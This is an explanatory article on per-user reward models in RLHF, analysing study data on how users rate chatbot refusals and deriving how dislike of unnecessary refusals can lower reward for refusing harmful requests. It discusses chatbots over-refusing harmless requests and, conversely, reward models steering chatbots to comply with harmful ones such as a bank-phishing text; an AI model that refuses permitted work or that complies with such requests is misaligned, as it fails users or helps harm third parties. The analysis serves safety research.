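# Reward models fitted to one user: when dislike of unnecessary refusals becomes a penalty on warranted ones

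## How a reward model is fitted to one user's ratings

A reward model scores responses to requests and is trained to predict which responses people prefer. Companies that build chatbots use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns from the comparisons, and the chatbot's language model is then trained to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Usually one reward model serves all users. A per-user reward model is fitted to one person's ratings, most often by adapting a shared model, called the base reward model.

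People fit reward models to individual users because tastes differ. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, gives the example of a pool of raters in which 60% like direct answers and 40% like nuanced caveats. A model that learns the average preference favors direct answers, which suits the 40% badly. Fitting a model to one user solves that problem, but it also lets that user's dislikes affect the score. Many people dislike it when a chatbot refuses a harmless request, and a model that learns this dislike from a user's ratings may also give lower scores to refusals of dangerous requests.

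### Preference pairs, thumbs and the Bradley–Terry formula

The usual training material is the preference pair: two responses to the same request, with a label for the one the user preferred. The Bradley–Terry formula, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons in general, connects these labels to scores. Write r(x, A) for the reward of response A to request x. Then

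P(user prefers A to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the model to make the user's recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the sum of −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)) over all the pairs.

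The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* that rewards of 100 and 50 explain a choice exactly as well as rewards of 50 and 0. Even the difference has no finite best value when a user always follows the same preference. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who always picks the shorter response, for whom the best-fitting difference is infinite. In practice, the size of the difference then depends on when training stops and on whatever else constrains the model.

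A thumbs up or down concerns a single response. Sometimes a pair is still available, for example when a user gives a thumbs down, asks for a new response and gives that one a thumbs up. Otherwise the trainer needs a threshold δ, the score above which this user counts as satisfied. Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PerSPL*, give a loss of this type, with z = 1 for an approved response and z = 0 for a disapproved one:

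loss = −[z log σ(r − δ) + (1 − z) log σ(δ − r)].

They apply it to labels that their system assigns to unrated responses, but the formula does not depend on where z comes from, so z can also be a user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The threshold only works if scores for different requests are comparable, and training on pairs does not make them so. In an example from Xu and colleagues, one request has responses that score 101 and 100, and another has responses that score 1 and 0. The model ranks both pairs correctly, yet no single threshold separates the good responses from the bad ones. They add a penalty that pulls the average score of each pair towards zero, which turns both pairs of scores into 0.5 and −0.5.

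### Making the model personal

The most direct approach is to train a separate model for each user. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, compared eight methods on three datasets and found separate models a strong baseline when each person had supplied plenty of pairs. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *One Adapts to Any* that a model trained from scratch on a few dozen pairs will overfit, memorising the examples and predicting little else. It is more practical to start from the base reward model. Dong and colleagues gave a shared model a single training pass over 30, 100 or 300 pairs from a new user. One pass over 30 pairs makes only a few small updates, so it should leave most of the base reward model intact. But every weight is free to change, and the loss has no term for preserving what the base model already got right, so more passes or more ratings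 can erode it. On two of the three datasets, fitting to individuals did reduce the model's accuracy on safety comparisons.

A second approach uses one model for all users and puts a user identifier before the request. One user's few dozen ratings, among many thousands, barely shift the shared weights, so the base model stays almost unchanged, and sometimes it changes so little that personalisation fails. On P-SOUPS, a synthetic dataset built from opposed preferences, Dong and colleagues' identifier model did not improve with more data.

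Many systems put the user's past pairs in the prompt instead of an identifier. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, tested how much such models rely on the ratings by swapping the preferred and rejected labels in the history. The swapped history describes a person with the opposite taste, yet about 86% of the initially correct predictions stayed the same. The models did use the history, which raised training accuracy on one dataset from 48% to 97%, but they seem to have relied on its content, such as which questions the user had asked, far more than on which responses the user preferred. Wang and colleagues propose giving each user a copy of a small part of the shared weights. Each past pair adds a correction to that copy, proportional to the difference between the model's internal representations of the preferred and rejected responses.

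Li and colleagues mix two losses. One, weighted α, scores each pair with the user's identity attached, and the other, weighted 1 − α, scores the same pair for a generic user. They set α to 0.5. Each user's vector is a shared vector plus a personal offset, and a user without any ratings gets the shared vector alone. They suggest that the shared part can stand for what people have in common on topics like factuality and safety. The loss does not enforce this, because it neither limits the size of an offset nor prevents the offset from affecting safety. Dong and colleagues used this mixed loss for a reward model and got the best accuracy of all their methods, up to 6% above separate models.

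Poddar and colleagues infer a latent user vector, a short list of numbers that represents the person's tastes. One network takes several pairs from the same person and produces a probability distribution over the vector, which the reward model uses as an extra input. During training, a penalty keeps the distribution close to a common prior. They compare this to a survey in which a new user answers two to eight questions. No weights change when a new user arrives, so the base model keeps what it has learned. The scores can still change a lot, because the reward can depend on the vector in any way that helped predict the training users' choices. In a test with two types of simulated user, one ranking responses by helpfulness and the other by honesty, their smaller model predicted 75% of choices, against 50% for an ordinary shared model.

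The last family builds each person's reward as a weighted sum of shared base rewards:

r_u(x, y) = w₁φ₁(x, y) + … + w_dφ_d(x, y).

The features φ are shared by all users, and only the weights w are specific to user u. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, learn the φs from many raters and freeze them. Fitting a new user is then a logistic regression with only a few weights to estimate, and about 30 ranked examples were enough for simulated users whose preferences depended on 13 countable features, such as length. With ten examples the method predicted about 70% of choices, while two general-purpose language models of the time, given the same ten examples in the prompt, did no better than chance. Learning the φs from data with rater identities mattered, because refitting only the last layer of an ordinary base reward model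 to each user gave no gain. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, use the same structure with ten responses per user, and their human judges preferred the result to GPT-4o's default responses 67% of the time. These methods leave the base rewards unchanged and fit all the weights to the user, so a weight can shrink to zero or change sign. Cai and colleagues limit this somewhat by taking only one or a few gradient steps from a starting mixture trained for that purpose.

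With real people, the gains from a few dozen ratings are small. Cai and colleagues report 65.3% accuracy on PRISM, a collection of rated conversations with people from many countries, against 64.4% for a shared model trained on the same data. On Chatbot Arena, with 12 pairs from each new user, Xu and colleagues reach 81.0% against 78.1%, also using a pool of unrated responses. Even so little data could do harm, because these figures average over ordinary pairs and might not reveal a large shift in the scores of one narrow class of response, such as refusals.

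### Refusals, caveats and the refusal margin

An unnecessary refusal, also called over-refusal, occurs when the chatbot declines a request it could have answered without harm. A refusal is warranted when answering the request would help someone do serious harm. A caveat is a warning or disclaimer that the chatbot includes in an answer.

The refusal margin expresses in one number how a reward model treats refusal of a particular request:

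M(x) = r(x, refusal) − r(x, compliance).

A positive margin M means that the model scores the refusal higher, and σ(M) is its estimate of the probability that the user prefers the refusal. Because the margin compares two responses to the same request, it needs no threshold and no comparison across requests. Its sign is more reliable than its size, because a consistent rater's choices only loosely determine the size of a difference.

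Requests can be benign or harmful and the chatbot can refuse or answer, which gives four cases.

| | The chatbot refuses | The chatbot answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Benign request** | A user asks how to kill a frozen program on a laptop, and the chatbot declines because of the word "kill". | A user asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, and the chatbot lists them. |
| **Harmful request** | A user asks how to read an ex-partner's messages in secret, and the chatbot declines. | A user asks for a text that poses as a bank to get a pensioner's card number, and the chatbot writes it. |

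A good reward model has a negative margin on the frozen program and a positive one on the ex-partner's messages. Suppose an overcautious base model has margins of 1 and 1.5, which put the probability that the user prefers a refusal at 73% and 82%. The user then marks down several refusals of requests like the first. If the fitting goes well, the margin on the frozen program drops to −1 and the margin on the messages stays at 1.5. If it goes badly, both margins drop by 2, so the margin on the messages becomes −0.5 and the probability that this user wants a refusal there falls to 38%. This can happen even if the user never rated a request like that one.

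### From reward to behaviour

A reward model only scores responses, so a wrong margin does damage only through how the developer uses the scores. The simplest use is best-of-n sampling, in which the language model produces n responses and the system shows the one with the highest reward. Barreto and colleagues tested this with up to 40 candidates per request. As n grew, their simulated users more often preferred the responses selected with the adapted model to those selected with the shared model.

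For refusals, best-of-n depends on the sign of the margin and hardly at all on its size. If a chatbot refuses the request about the ex-partner's messages 95% of the time, there is a 56% chance that at least one of 16 samples complies, and an 87% chance with 40 samples. A reward model with a margin of −0.5 will pick the compliant response whenever there is one, while a model with a positive margin will pick a refusal whenever there is one.

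Guided decoding applies the reward while the language model generates text. At each step, the system raises the probability of continuations that score well and lowers the rest. Most refusals are recognizable from their first few words, so a negative margin can steer the text away from a refusal at the start. Scores for unfinished text are less reliable if the reward model was trained only on whole responses.

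The developer can also train the language model itself, which in this role goes by the name of policy. The training objective that Li and colleagues set out maximises the reward minus β times the policy's divergence from its starting point π₀. Its solution is a policy that gives response y a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β). If all refusals of a request earn one reward and all compliant answers another, it follows that

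new odds of refusing = old odds of refusing × exp(M / β).

If a policy starts with a 95% refusal rate, or odds of 19 to 1, a margin of −0.5 with β = 1 lowers the rate only to 92%. With β = 0.1, which lets the policy move much further from its starting point, the rate falls to about 11%. Training a separate policy for each person takes a lot of compute, so Poddar and colleagues train a single policy that takes the user vector as an input. Barreto and colleagues point to existing methods that turn a user's weights into a policy without further training.

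A model trained on preferences can also take them well beyond its training examples. Li and colleagues took ten annotators of Reddit summaries and relabelled their choices so that seven always preferred the longer summary and three the shorter. They then trained a language model with direct preference optimisation, which learns from the pairs without a separate reward model. For the three annotators who preferred shorter summaries, the model produced empty text, although the training data contained no empty summaries.

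## What users' ratings of refusals record

A per-user reward model can learn to penalise refusals only from the refusals its user has rated, so what it learns depends on which requests the chatbot declined. People rate refusals badly when they can compare one with an answer, but refusals account for a small share of users' complaints. Few researchers have checked whether the refused requests were harmless, so the common assumption that users mostly mark down unnecessary refusals is largely untested.

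### Votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public website where a user types a request, sees responses from two anonymous chatbots and votes for one or declares a tie. Because users vote on responses to their own requests, the votes resemble the data that a per-user reward model would get. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 of these comparisons, all single requests without a follow-up. Pasch labelled 3,500 responses by hand, trained a text classifier on them and ran it over the whole set. On responses held back from training, the classifier agreed with the hand labels 88% of the time.

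The labels separate ethical refusals, where the chatbot cites safety, law or decency, from technical ones, where it lacks the data or the ability. A response counts as a refusal even if it gives a reason or suggests something else. If it attempts the task and adds a warning, it counts as an answer with a caveat. The votes came out as follows, in percent:

| Response | Share of all responses | Win | Loss | Tie |
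|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 87.2 | 36 | 33 | 31 |
| Answer with an ethical caveat | 1.2 | 38 | 34 | 28 |
| Answer with a technical caveat | 5.7 | 30 | 39 | 31 |
| Technical refusal | 3.2 | 16 | 46 | 39 |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7 | 8 | 51 | 41 |
| Ethical refusal, request flagged by a moderation tool | 0.8 | 11 | 43 | 45 |
| Ethical refusal, request not flagged | 1.9 | 7 | 55 | 38 |

Ethical refusals won 8% of their comparisons, against 36% for normal answers. The 8% is a share of all comparisons, including ties and cases in which the other chatbot refused too. Without the ties, ethical refusals won about 14% of the votes. When the other response was a normal answer, they won 4%. Pasch also ran a regression that controls for which chatbots were competing, the length of the responses and how closely they matched the request. The estimated drop in win rate was 37 percentage points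 for an ethical refusal and 21 for a technical refusal.

Pasch checked whether the refused requests were harmless by running them through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags categories such as hate, violence and illegal activity. The tool left 70% of them unflagged. Many of those were light-hearted, such as jokes or questions about cheating in video games, so most of the ethical refusals that Arena users saw were probably unnecessary. The tool is only a rough guide to harm, though, because it can miss a subtly dangerous request or flag violent fiction that a chatbot could write safely.

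Users were more lenient toward refusals when the tool had flagged the request, but those refusals still lost more often than they won. Pasch reports a win-to-loss ratio of 0.28 on flagged requests and 0.13 on the others. In the Bradley–Terry formula, these ratios correspond to reward gaps of about −1.3 and −2.0. Refusals did best on requests the tool classed as illicit, with 15% wins and 34% losses, a gap of about −0.8. The gaps against an answer that complied would be wider, since some of the competing responses were also refusals. So some of the penalty on warranted refusals may already be in the votes, before any model generalises from one kind of request to another.

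### A method that finds preferences without being told where to look

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) examines which qualities the preference pairs in seven widely used datasets reward and punish, without deciding beforehand which ones to check. Refusals came up in that analysis.

Their method starts with text embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. For each pair of responses A and B, they subtract the embedding of B from that of A. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to reconstruct this difference using about four of its 32 features for each pair. The sign of a feature's value shows which response has more of that feature.

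At this point a feature is only a number. To interpret it, the researchers give a language model five pairs on which the feature is strong and ask it to describe briefly how the responses differ. A second model reads 300 other pairs and marks which response in each fits the description better. The researchers drop the feature if these marks do not correlate with the feature's values.

Last, they estimate how each feature z relates to the users' choices, with a regression that also includes ℓ, the difference in word count:

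P(user prefers A) = σ(α + βz + γℓ).

They use β to compute the change in win rate between a response with more of the feature than its rival and one with less, at equal length.

On Chatbot Arena, the language model described the feature with the largest effect as "refuses user's request". It was present in 16% of pairs and lowered the win rate by 31 points. Because the researchers shuffle which response is A and which is B, the two sides of the comparison mirror each other, so a 31-point drop means that the response with more refusal won about 35% of the decided votes, well above the 14% in Pasch's data. The feature seems to cover softer refusals too, since a language model that checked the pairs for explicit refusals found one in only 8.8% of them.

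The embeddings cover the responses but not the request, so the feature does not separate refusals of harmless requests from refusals of harmful ones. Movva and colleagues therefore read the pairs on which it was strongest. In these, one chatbot had correctly refused a toxic request, the other had usually produced unsafe content, and the voters overwhelmingly chose the unsafe response. The researchers relabel such pairs before training. The four examples they print are all requests for fiction, some sexual and some macabre. A chatbot has good reason to decline some of these stories, but few of them would help anyone do serious harm. Votes on lurid fiction are also weak evidence of how the same people would vote on a request for help with fraud. Pasch's figures suggest a difference too, with refusals winning 5% of the votes on requests flagged as sexual or violent and 15% on illicit ones.

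Movva and colleagues stress that a short description never fully captures a feature and that one should read the pairs behind it. Another Arena feature, producing explicit or erotic content instead of refusing, shows why. It raised the win rate by only 1 point, which fits poorly with the simple idea that users reward anything a cautious chatbot would decline.

### Annotators who prefer the refusal

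The same method gives the opposite result on two datasets that researchers built with safety in mind. HH-RLHF is a collection of comparisons that Anthropic gathered from paid annotators to train a helpful and harmless assistant. PKU-SafeRLHF, from Peking University, consists of comparisons on safety. The features that bear on refusal, with the change in win rate for the response that has more of each, are these:

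| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing | −14 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 | 23% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request instead of refusing | −34 | 27% |
| PRISM | Gives an informative answer instead of refusing or replying briefly | +44 | 23% |
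| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on controversial topics | −14 | 20% |

According to their descriptions, the two features that favour refusal concern violent, illegal or otherwise harmful requests. In PRISM, whose annotators talked with chatbots about contested subjects such as abortion and religion, most of the requests were probably harmless. The two HH-RLHF rows are the most useful for anyone building a per-user reward model. Annotators in that dataset disliked both evasive answers and compliance with violent or illegal requests, so people can hold both preferences at once, and a set of ratings can contain both if it includes requests that bring out each. The HH-RLHF figures are less secure than the Arena ones, because the 32 features recover only 30% of a full reward model's predictive gain over guessing on HH-RLHF, compared with 93% on Arena. Much of what the HH-RLHF annotators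 cared about therefore lies outside the list.

The researchers attribute the differences between datasets to context. Arena voters typed the request themselves and usually wanted an answer, while paid annotators have less of a stake in it. If the researchers are right, a user's ratings in daily use will look more like Arena's than HH-RLHF's, even if the same person would favour refusals when working as an annotator.

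These are disagreements between datasets. The case for personal refusal preferences depends instead on whether individual people disagree about refusals in a stable way. Movva and colleagues measured individual differences only on Community Alignment, a dataset that records who gave each rating. They estimated how much the effect of each feature varied between annotators. The preference for paragraphs or bulleted lists varied most, with about twice the spread of any other feature. Most annotators preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. They found no refusal feature in that dataset. One language model had written all the candidate responses, with an instruction to vary the values they expressed, so the responses differed in content but hardly ever in whether they answered. We can therefore learn little from these ratings about annotators' preferences on refusals.

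### What users do after a refusal

Votes leave out people who just close the window. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used two public collections of real conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, to examine whether refused users send another message after the chatbot's first reply.

Comparing refused users with everyone else would overstate how much refusals drive people away, because chatbots refuse risky requests most often and the people who send those are less likely to continue even if they get an answer. Kireyev avoids this problem by using the randomness in how chatbots generate text, since a model given the same request twice may refuse once and answer once. For example, two people sent Vicuna-13b, an open chatbot from 2023, the same request for a speech of the kind that gangsters give to their younger brothers, "a little more violent". It refused one of them, who left, and answered the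 other, who continued the conversation.

Exact duplicates are too few for a precise estimate, so the main analysis includes every conversation in the sample. It uses an embedding of the request and a moderation score to predict how likely the chatbot was to refuse and how likely the user was to continue after a refusal and after an answer. It then corrects these predictions using what actually happened, giving extra weight to conversations in which the chatbot gave the less likely response. The method works only if the embedding and the score capture everything that affects both the refusal and the user's decision to leave. Kireyev tested how sensitive the results are to hidden factors. In six of the 13 well-measured cases, a hidden factor would have to change the odds of refusal more than threefold to overturn the estimate.

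Each of the 13 cases is one model in one pool of conversations. In seven, a refusal lowered the share of users who continued by 3 to 17 points. The other six showed no clear effect. The largest loss was 17.4 points, for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. It shrank to 13.4 points in the November 2023 version and 9.8 in the January 2024 version. The adjustment mattered a great deal for some models. Refused users of Koala-13b were 21 points less likely to continue than others, but the adjustment reduced that gap to 3 points, which could be noise.

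The sample contains only requests that scored above 0.01 on OpenAI's moderation tool. Kireyev calls these requests risky, but the threshold is low enough to include the gangster speech, which scored 0.03. The sample therefore mixes unnecessary refusals with warranted ones and leaves out most plainly innocent requests. Its figures do not show how much either kind of refusal alone lowers users' ratings.

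The users also differ. The same version of GPT-4o lost 7.6 points per refusal in ordinary traffic and 2.9 in a pool that Kireyev had enriched with risky requests. In a GPT-3.5 pool, refused users seemed more likely to continue, although the estimate is too uncertain to rule out no effect. Of those who typed something after a refusal in that pool, 78% repeated the request or pushed it further. Someone who retries probably disliked the refusal as much as someone who leaves, but measuring re-engagement puts them in opposite categories.

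Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, provide the main evidence against the idea that refusals drive low ratings. They studied the same two collections and looked for feedback in what users typed next, such as praise, a correction or a rephrased request. From each collection they took 1,000 turns that drew negative feedback, 1,000 that drew positive feedback and 1,000 at random, then grouped the chatbots' responses by similarity to find the refusals. Refusals made up about 2.5% of responses in LMSYS-Chat-1M and less than 1% in WildChat, and they were no more common where users gave negative feedback. The researchers conclude that users mostly react to poor answers.

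The comparison could have missed a moderate difference. At 2.5%, a group of 1,000 turns contains about 25 refusals, and the rate among complaints would have to approach 4% to be distinguishable from chance. The groups were also mixed, because the model that picked out the feedback missed almost two-thirds of what humans had marked, and about four in ten of the messages it picked out contained no feedback. Some users also never send another message after a refusal, as Kireyev's figures show. These problems don't affect the low overall refusal rate, which agrees with the 2.7% rate of ethical refusals in Pasch's data, so most low ratings must concern something other than a refusal.

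Liu and colleagues did not separate refusals of benign requests from refusals of harmful ones. They did find that the user messages that led to positive feedback were slightly more toxic than average. Some users in those conversations praised the chatbot for not refusing improper requests, and in LMSYS-Chat-1M many were trying to talk it out of its restrictions. High ratings can thus count against warranted refusals too, even if the user never rates a refusal.

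### Wording, missing help and caveats

A refused user does not get the answer and also has to read a particular form of words. Someone may mind the first and not the second. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, tried to tell them apart with an experiment. They recruited 480 people in the United States, and each rated eight responses, which gave 3,840 ratings in all. Every request had neutral wording, and the researchers assigned each participant a motive for sending it. A request for classic jokes, for example, could come from a humorist compiling a coffee-table book or from someone who wanted to turn the jokes against particular people. GPT-4o wrote five responses to each request:

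- a direct refusal, with no reason
- a refusal with an explanation
- a redirection, which declines and offers related information
- partial compliance, which stays on the topic, gives only general information and never says that it is refusing
- full compliance

Participants rated each response on seven-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness, satisfaction, transparency and frustration. They liked full compliance best, whatever their assigned motive, and direct refusal least. Partial compliance lowered ratings less than half as much as direct refusal did on every positive measure. Explanations and redirections fell between partial compliance and direct refusal, with explanations rated slightly higher than redirections, especially on transparency.

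Partial compliance withholds the specifics the user asked for, just as a flat refusal does. If it lowers ratings less than half as much, then more than half of the dislike of a flat refusal must come from something other than the missing specifics. The cause could be the refusal's wording or its lack of general information. Participants may also not have noticed that partial compliance was a refusal, since the researchers designed these responses to seem cooperative. In that case, a good rating for partial compliance may reflect a misunderstanding, and a reward model that learns from it would reward vagueness.

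How well a response matched participants' expectations explained the largest share of the variation in ratings on every scale, while the motive they were assigned for asking explained almost none. The chatbot's behaviour also shaped what participants considered ethically appropriate. Someone used to a chatbot that always complies may therefore rate the same refusal lower than someone used to a cautious chatbot.

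The motive did matter in one respect. Participants given a malicious motive reacted more negatively to refusals than those given a benign one. This seems to conflict with Pasch's finding that voters were more lenient about refusals of flagged requests, but the two studies measure different things. A flagged request on Chatbot Arena is visibly harmful, and some of the people who send one are testing whether the chatbot will refuse. In the experiment, only the motive was harmful. Participants had to act it out, and the researchers could not check how well they stayed in role. The researchers also screened every response for harmful content, so no participant could see and reward truly dangerous help.

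Zheng and colleagues also had five publicly available reward models and GPT-4o rank the five kinds of response. These rankings mostly disagreed with the participants'. Partial compliance often came last, and several models put direct refusal first when the motive was malicious. On a second set of 440 requests that look harmful on the surface, two of the reward models ranked full compliance highest whatever the motive. A base reward model may therefore start with a refusal margin that is too high on some requests or already negative on others, which affects how far a user's ratings have to move the margin.

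*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) also examines the effect of adding a reason to a refusal, in an experiment that varied how often an AI refused and whether it explained itself. Participants were most satisfied with genuine answers, less satisfied with hallucinations (plausible but false answers), and least satisfied with refusals. When refusals were rare, an explanation raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. Even so, participants who met rare refusals with explanations were slightly less satisfied on average than those who met no refusals. The comparison with hallucinations suggests that the AI declined questions it could not answer reliably, which would make the questions harmless and the refusals technical in Pasch's sense. Participants' need for cognitive closure, a personality measure of how badly someone wants a definite answer, made no significant difference to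 the ranking. This is weak evidence against the idea that distaste for refusals is a personal trait, since it comes from one scale in one experiment.

Conversation logs also show that wording matters. In Pasch's data, ethical refusals won 9 points more often for each standard deviation of added length, and 1.6 points more often for each standard deviation of closer match to the request. Kireyev found that short refusals by the November 2023 version of GPT-4 reduced re-engagement by 16.6 points, and long ones by 9.6. But a longer refusal is more likely to contain an alternative or some partial help, so these figures cannot separate the effect of a kinder tone from that of a more useful response.

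Comparing ethical with technical refusals isolates the reason a little better, because neither gives the user what they asked for. In Pasch's regression, the penalty for ethical refusals was 16 points larger than for technical ones. Pasch suggests that users take an ethical refusal as a judgement on them, and a technical refusal only as an admission of a limit. But the two kinds of refusal also follow different requests. If a question needs live data, the other chatbot probably cannot answer it either, so the technical refusal is compared with a weaker response. When a chatbot refuses on ethical grounds, the other has often answered, which shows the user that the refusal was a choice.

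Users penalize caveats far less than refusals. In Pasch's regression, an ethical caveat lowers an answer's win rate by 7 points, about a fifth of the drop for an ethical refusal. Answers with an ethical caveat had a raw win rate of 38%, higher than that of normal answers, but mainly because many of them were compared with refusals. Against normal answers they won 27%. The classifier learned this category from only about 100 labelled responses, so the exact numbers are somewhat uncertain.

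Movva and colleagues report a larger effect on Arena, where a feature for cautious, noncommittal framing was present in 22% of pairs and lowered the win rate by 21 points. The feature covers disclaimers, hypothetical phrasing and attributing claims to other people, and a response with all of these may never commit to an answer. Users may resent hedging that replaces an answer even if they tolerate a warning attached to one. In PRISM, responses that avoided the phrase "As an AI" had a win rate 5 points higher, which suggests that users slightly dislike stock phrases in themselves. Most of these caveats accompanied ordinary answers, so the penalty is weak evidence about how users rate warnings on dangerous topics, where a caveat might be the only protection the user gets.

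### What a low rating leaves unsaid

One user's ratings usually contain few refusals. Suppose someone rates 30 pairs, the fewest that Dong and colleagues gave their models for a new user. At the rate in Pasch's data, one or two of those 60 responses would be ethical refusals. Fewer than two in five such users would see at least one ethical refusal of a request that a moderation tool flags. These estimates assume that refusals are spread evenly across users. In practice, refusals are concentrated among users who send provocative requests, so a few users will have rated many refusals and most almost none.

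A low rating doesn't record the user's reason for giving it. Suppose four users each give a refusal a thumbs down. The first asked how to kill a frozen program and thinks the chatbot misunderstood a harmless question. The second asked the same thing, but found the one-line reply curt and would have been content with a polite one that pointed to the manual. The third wanted to read an ex-partner's messages in secret, and the chatbot wouldn't explain how. The fourth is testing the chatbot and marks down anything that isn't an answer. Perhaps only the first would call the refusal unnecessary, and some users who find a refusal unnecessary never rate it because they have already closed the window. If the chatbot then produces an answer and the user approves it, the trainer receives the same record from all four, a preference pair with the refusal marked as rejected.

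## Why ratings of unnecessary refusals can lower the reward for warranted ones

A per-user reward model has to score refusals of requests that its user never sent, and the user's past ratings are consistent with more than one way of scoring them. The same problem arises whenever someone infers preferences from choices. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. Most people would guess that the small classes attracted the student, and nobody would suggest Brown's earlier place in the alphabet. Without this background knowledge built in, the Bradley–Terry formula treats every difference between the two options that the model's features represent as an equally plausible cause of the choice.

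A user who rejects a refusal to explain how to kill a frozen program may dislike all refusals, or only refusals without a good reason. Either dislike would lead to this choice, but only the first would lead the user to reject a refusal of the request about the ex-partner's messages.

### Two readings of the same ratings

Let R(y) be 1 if response y is a refusal and 0 if it is an answer, and let H(x) be 1 if request x is harmful and 0 if it is benign. A simple per-user reward is

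r_u(x, y) = r₀(x, y) + δ·R(y) + γ·R(y)·H(x).

Here r₀ is the base reward, δ is the user's adjustment for refusals in general, and γ is a further adjustment that applies only when the request is harmful. A term in H(x) alone would have no effect, because both responses in a pair belong to the same request and the term would cancel. The refusal margin is then

M_u(x) = M₀(x) + δ + γ·H(x).

Suppose the user has rated only benign requests and rejected the refusal each time. Each pair adds log(1 + e^(M₀ + δ)) to the loss. This expression falls as δ becomes more negative, so training lowers δ. It does not contain γ, so the gradient for γ is zero and the model fits the ratings equally well whatever the value of γ.

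Under the blanket reading of the ratings, γ = 0 and the model penalises every refusal by the same amount. Under the conditional reading, γ = −δ, so the two adjustments cancel on harmful requests and the model penalises only unnecessary refusals. Both readings give every recorded choice the same probability, and more benign pairs would not distinguish them. Carry-over is the change in margin on harmful requests divided by the change on benign ones, which equals (δ + γ)/δ. It is 1 under the blanket reading and 0 under the conditional one.

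Since the ratings cannot settle γ, something else in the training does. Trainers commonly add a penalty that keeps adjustments small, such as δ²/2 + γ²/2. With no ratings to move it, γ stays at zero, and the result is the blanket reading. But this depends on how the trainer wrote the formula. The same set of possible rewards can also take the form

r_u(x, y) = r₀(x, y) + a·R(y)·(1 − H(x)) + b·R(y)·H(x),

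with one adjustment for refusing benign requests and another for refusing harmful ones. If the trainer penalises a²/2 + b²/2, the same ratings lower a and leave b at zero, so carry-over is 0.

Nobody writes such features by hand for a neural reward model. The model has its own internal features φ, and carry-over depends on how they represent refusals. Consider a reward that is linear in φ, with a penalty on the squared change in its weights. Let d_b be the difference in features between refusing and answering a benign request, and d_h the same difference for a harmful one. If all the rated pairs share the same d_b, each of them moves the weights along d_b, so the total change is a multiple of d_b and

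carry-over = (d_b · d_h) / (d_b · d_b).

This equals the cosine of the angle between the two differences, multiplied by the length of d_h over the length of d_b. A cosine of 1 means the two directions coincide, and 0 means they are unrelated. Carry-over is 1 if a model represents all refusals in the same way, and 0 if it represents unnecessary and warranted refusals as unrelated.

### Hidden context

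Hidden context is any variable that affects people's choices but is missing from the data. In an ordinary shared reward model, the rater's identity is hidden context. Poddar and colleagues' shared model lacked this information and did no better than guessing. A per-user model removes the uncertainty about who the rater is, but the user's reason for each choice is still hidden.

A reward model reads the request, so it may be able to tell harmful requests from benign ones. If its features do not capture harmfulness, however, the fit averages over both kinds. Suppose a user rejects the refusal in 100 benign pairs and prefers it in three harmful ones. A model that cannot distinguish the two kinds of request fits a single reward margin for refusal, and without regularization the best-fitting value is log(3/100), or about −3.5. The model then predicts a 3% chance that the user prefers refusal on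 a harmful request, although the user preferred it on all three.

Training a reward model to predict ordinary choices accurately does little to make it distinguish unnecessary refusals from warranted ones. When Movva and colleagues predicted people's choices from embeddings of the responses, adding the request did not improve the predictions. They suspect this is because responses often reveal what the user asked for. Their result is an average over typical pairs of responses, and a feature that matters only for rare harmful requests would hardly change it.

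Some developers add the missing information about whether a refusal was warranted. *WildReward* (2026) trains a reward model on users' reactions in real conversations, and uses a language model to read each request and response and label refusals as correct or false. The same user reaction can then count differently depending on the request.

### A worked example

Suppose a base reward model has a refusal margin of −1 on benign requests and +2 on harmful ones. Its scores already have the right sign, and it puts the chance that a user prefers refusal at 27% on benign requests and 88% on harmful ones. A new user rates n benign pairs, each with one refusal and one answer, and always prefers the answer. The trainer minimises

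n·log(1 + e^(δ − 1)) + δ²/2,

with the same kind of penalty on γ, which therefore stays at zero. Setting the derivative to zero gives δ = −n·σ(δ − 1), and solving this numerically gives the following values.

| Benign pairs rated | δ | Margin on benign requests | Margin on harmful requests | Estimated chance that the user prefers refusal of a harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 2 | 88% |
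| 30 | −1.77 | −2.77 | 0.23 | 56% |
| 100 | −2.62 | −3.62 | −0.62 | 35% |
| 300 | −3.45 | −4.45 | −1.45 | 19% |

The margin on harmful requests turns negative at the 43rd pair. The user gains little in return, because the base model already scored answers to benign requests higher than refusals. Further pairs only increase the model's confidence in those choices, and they do so while lowering its score for warranted refusals.

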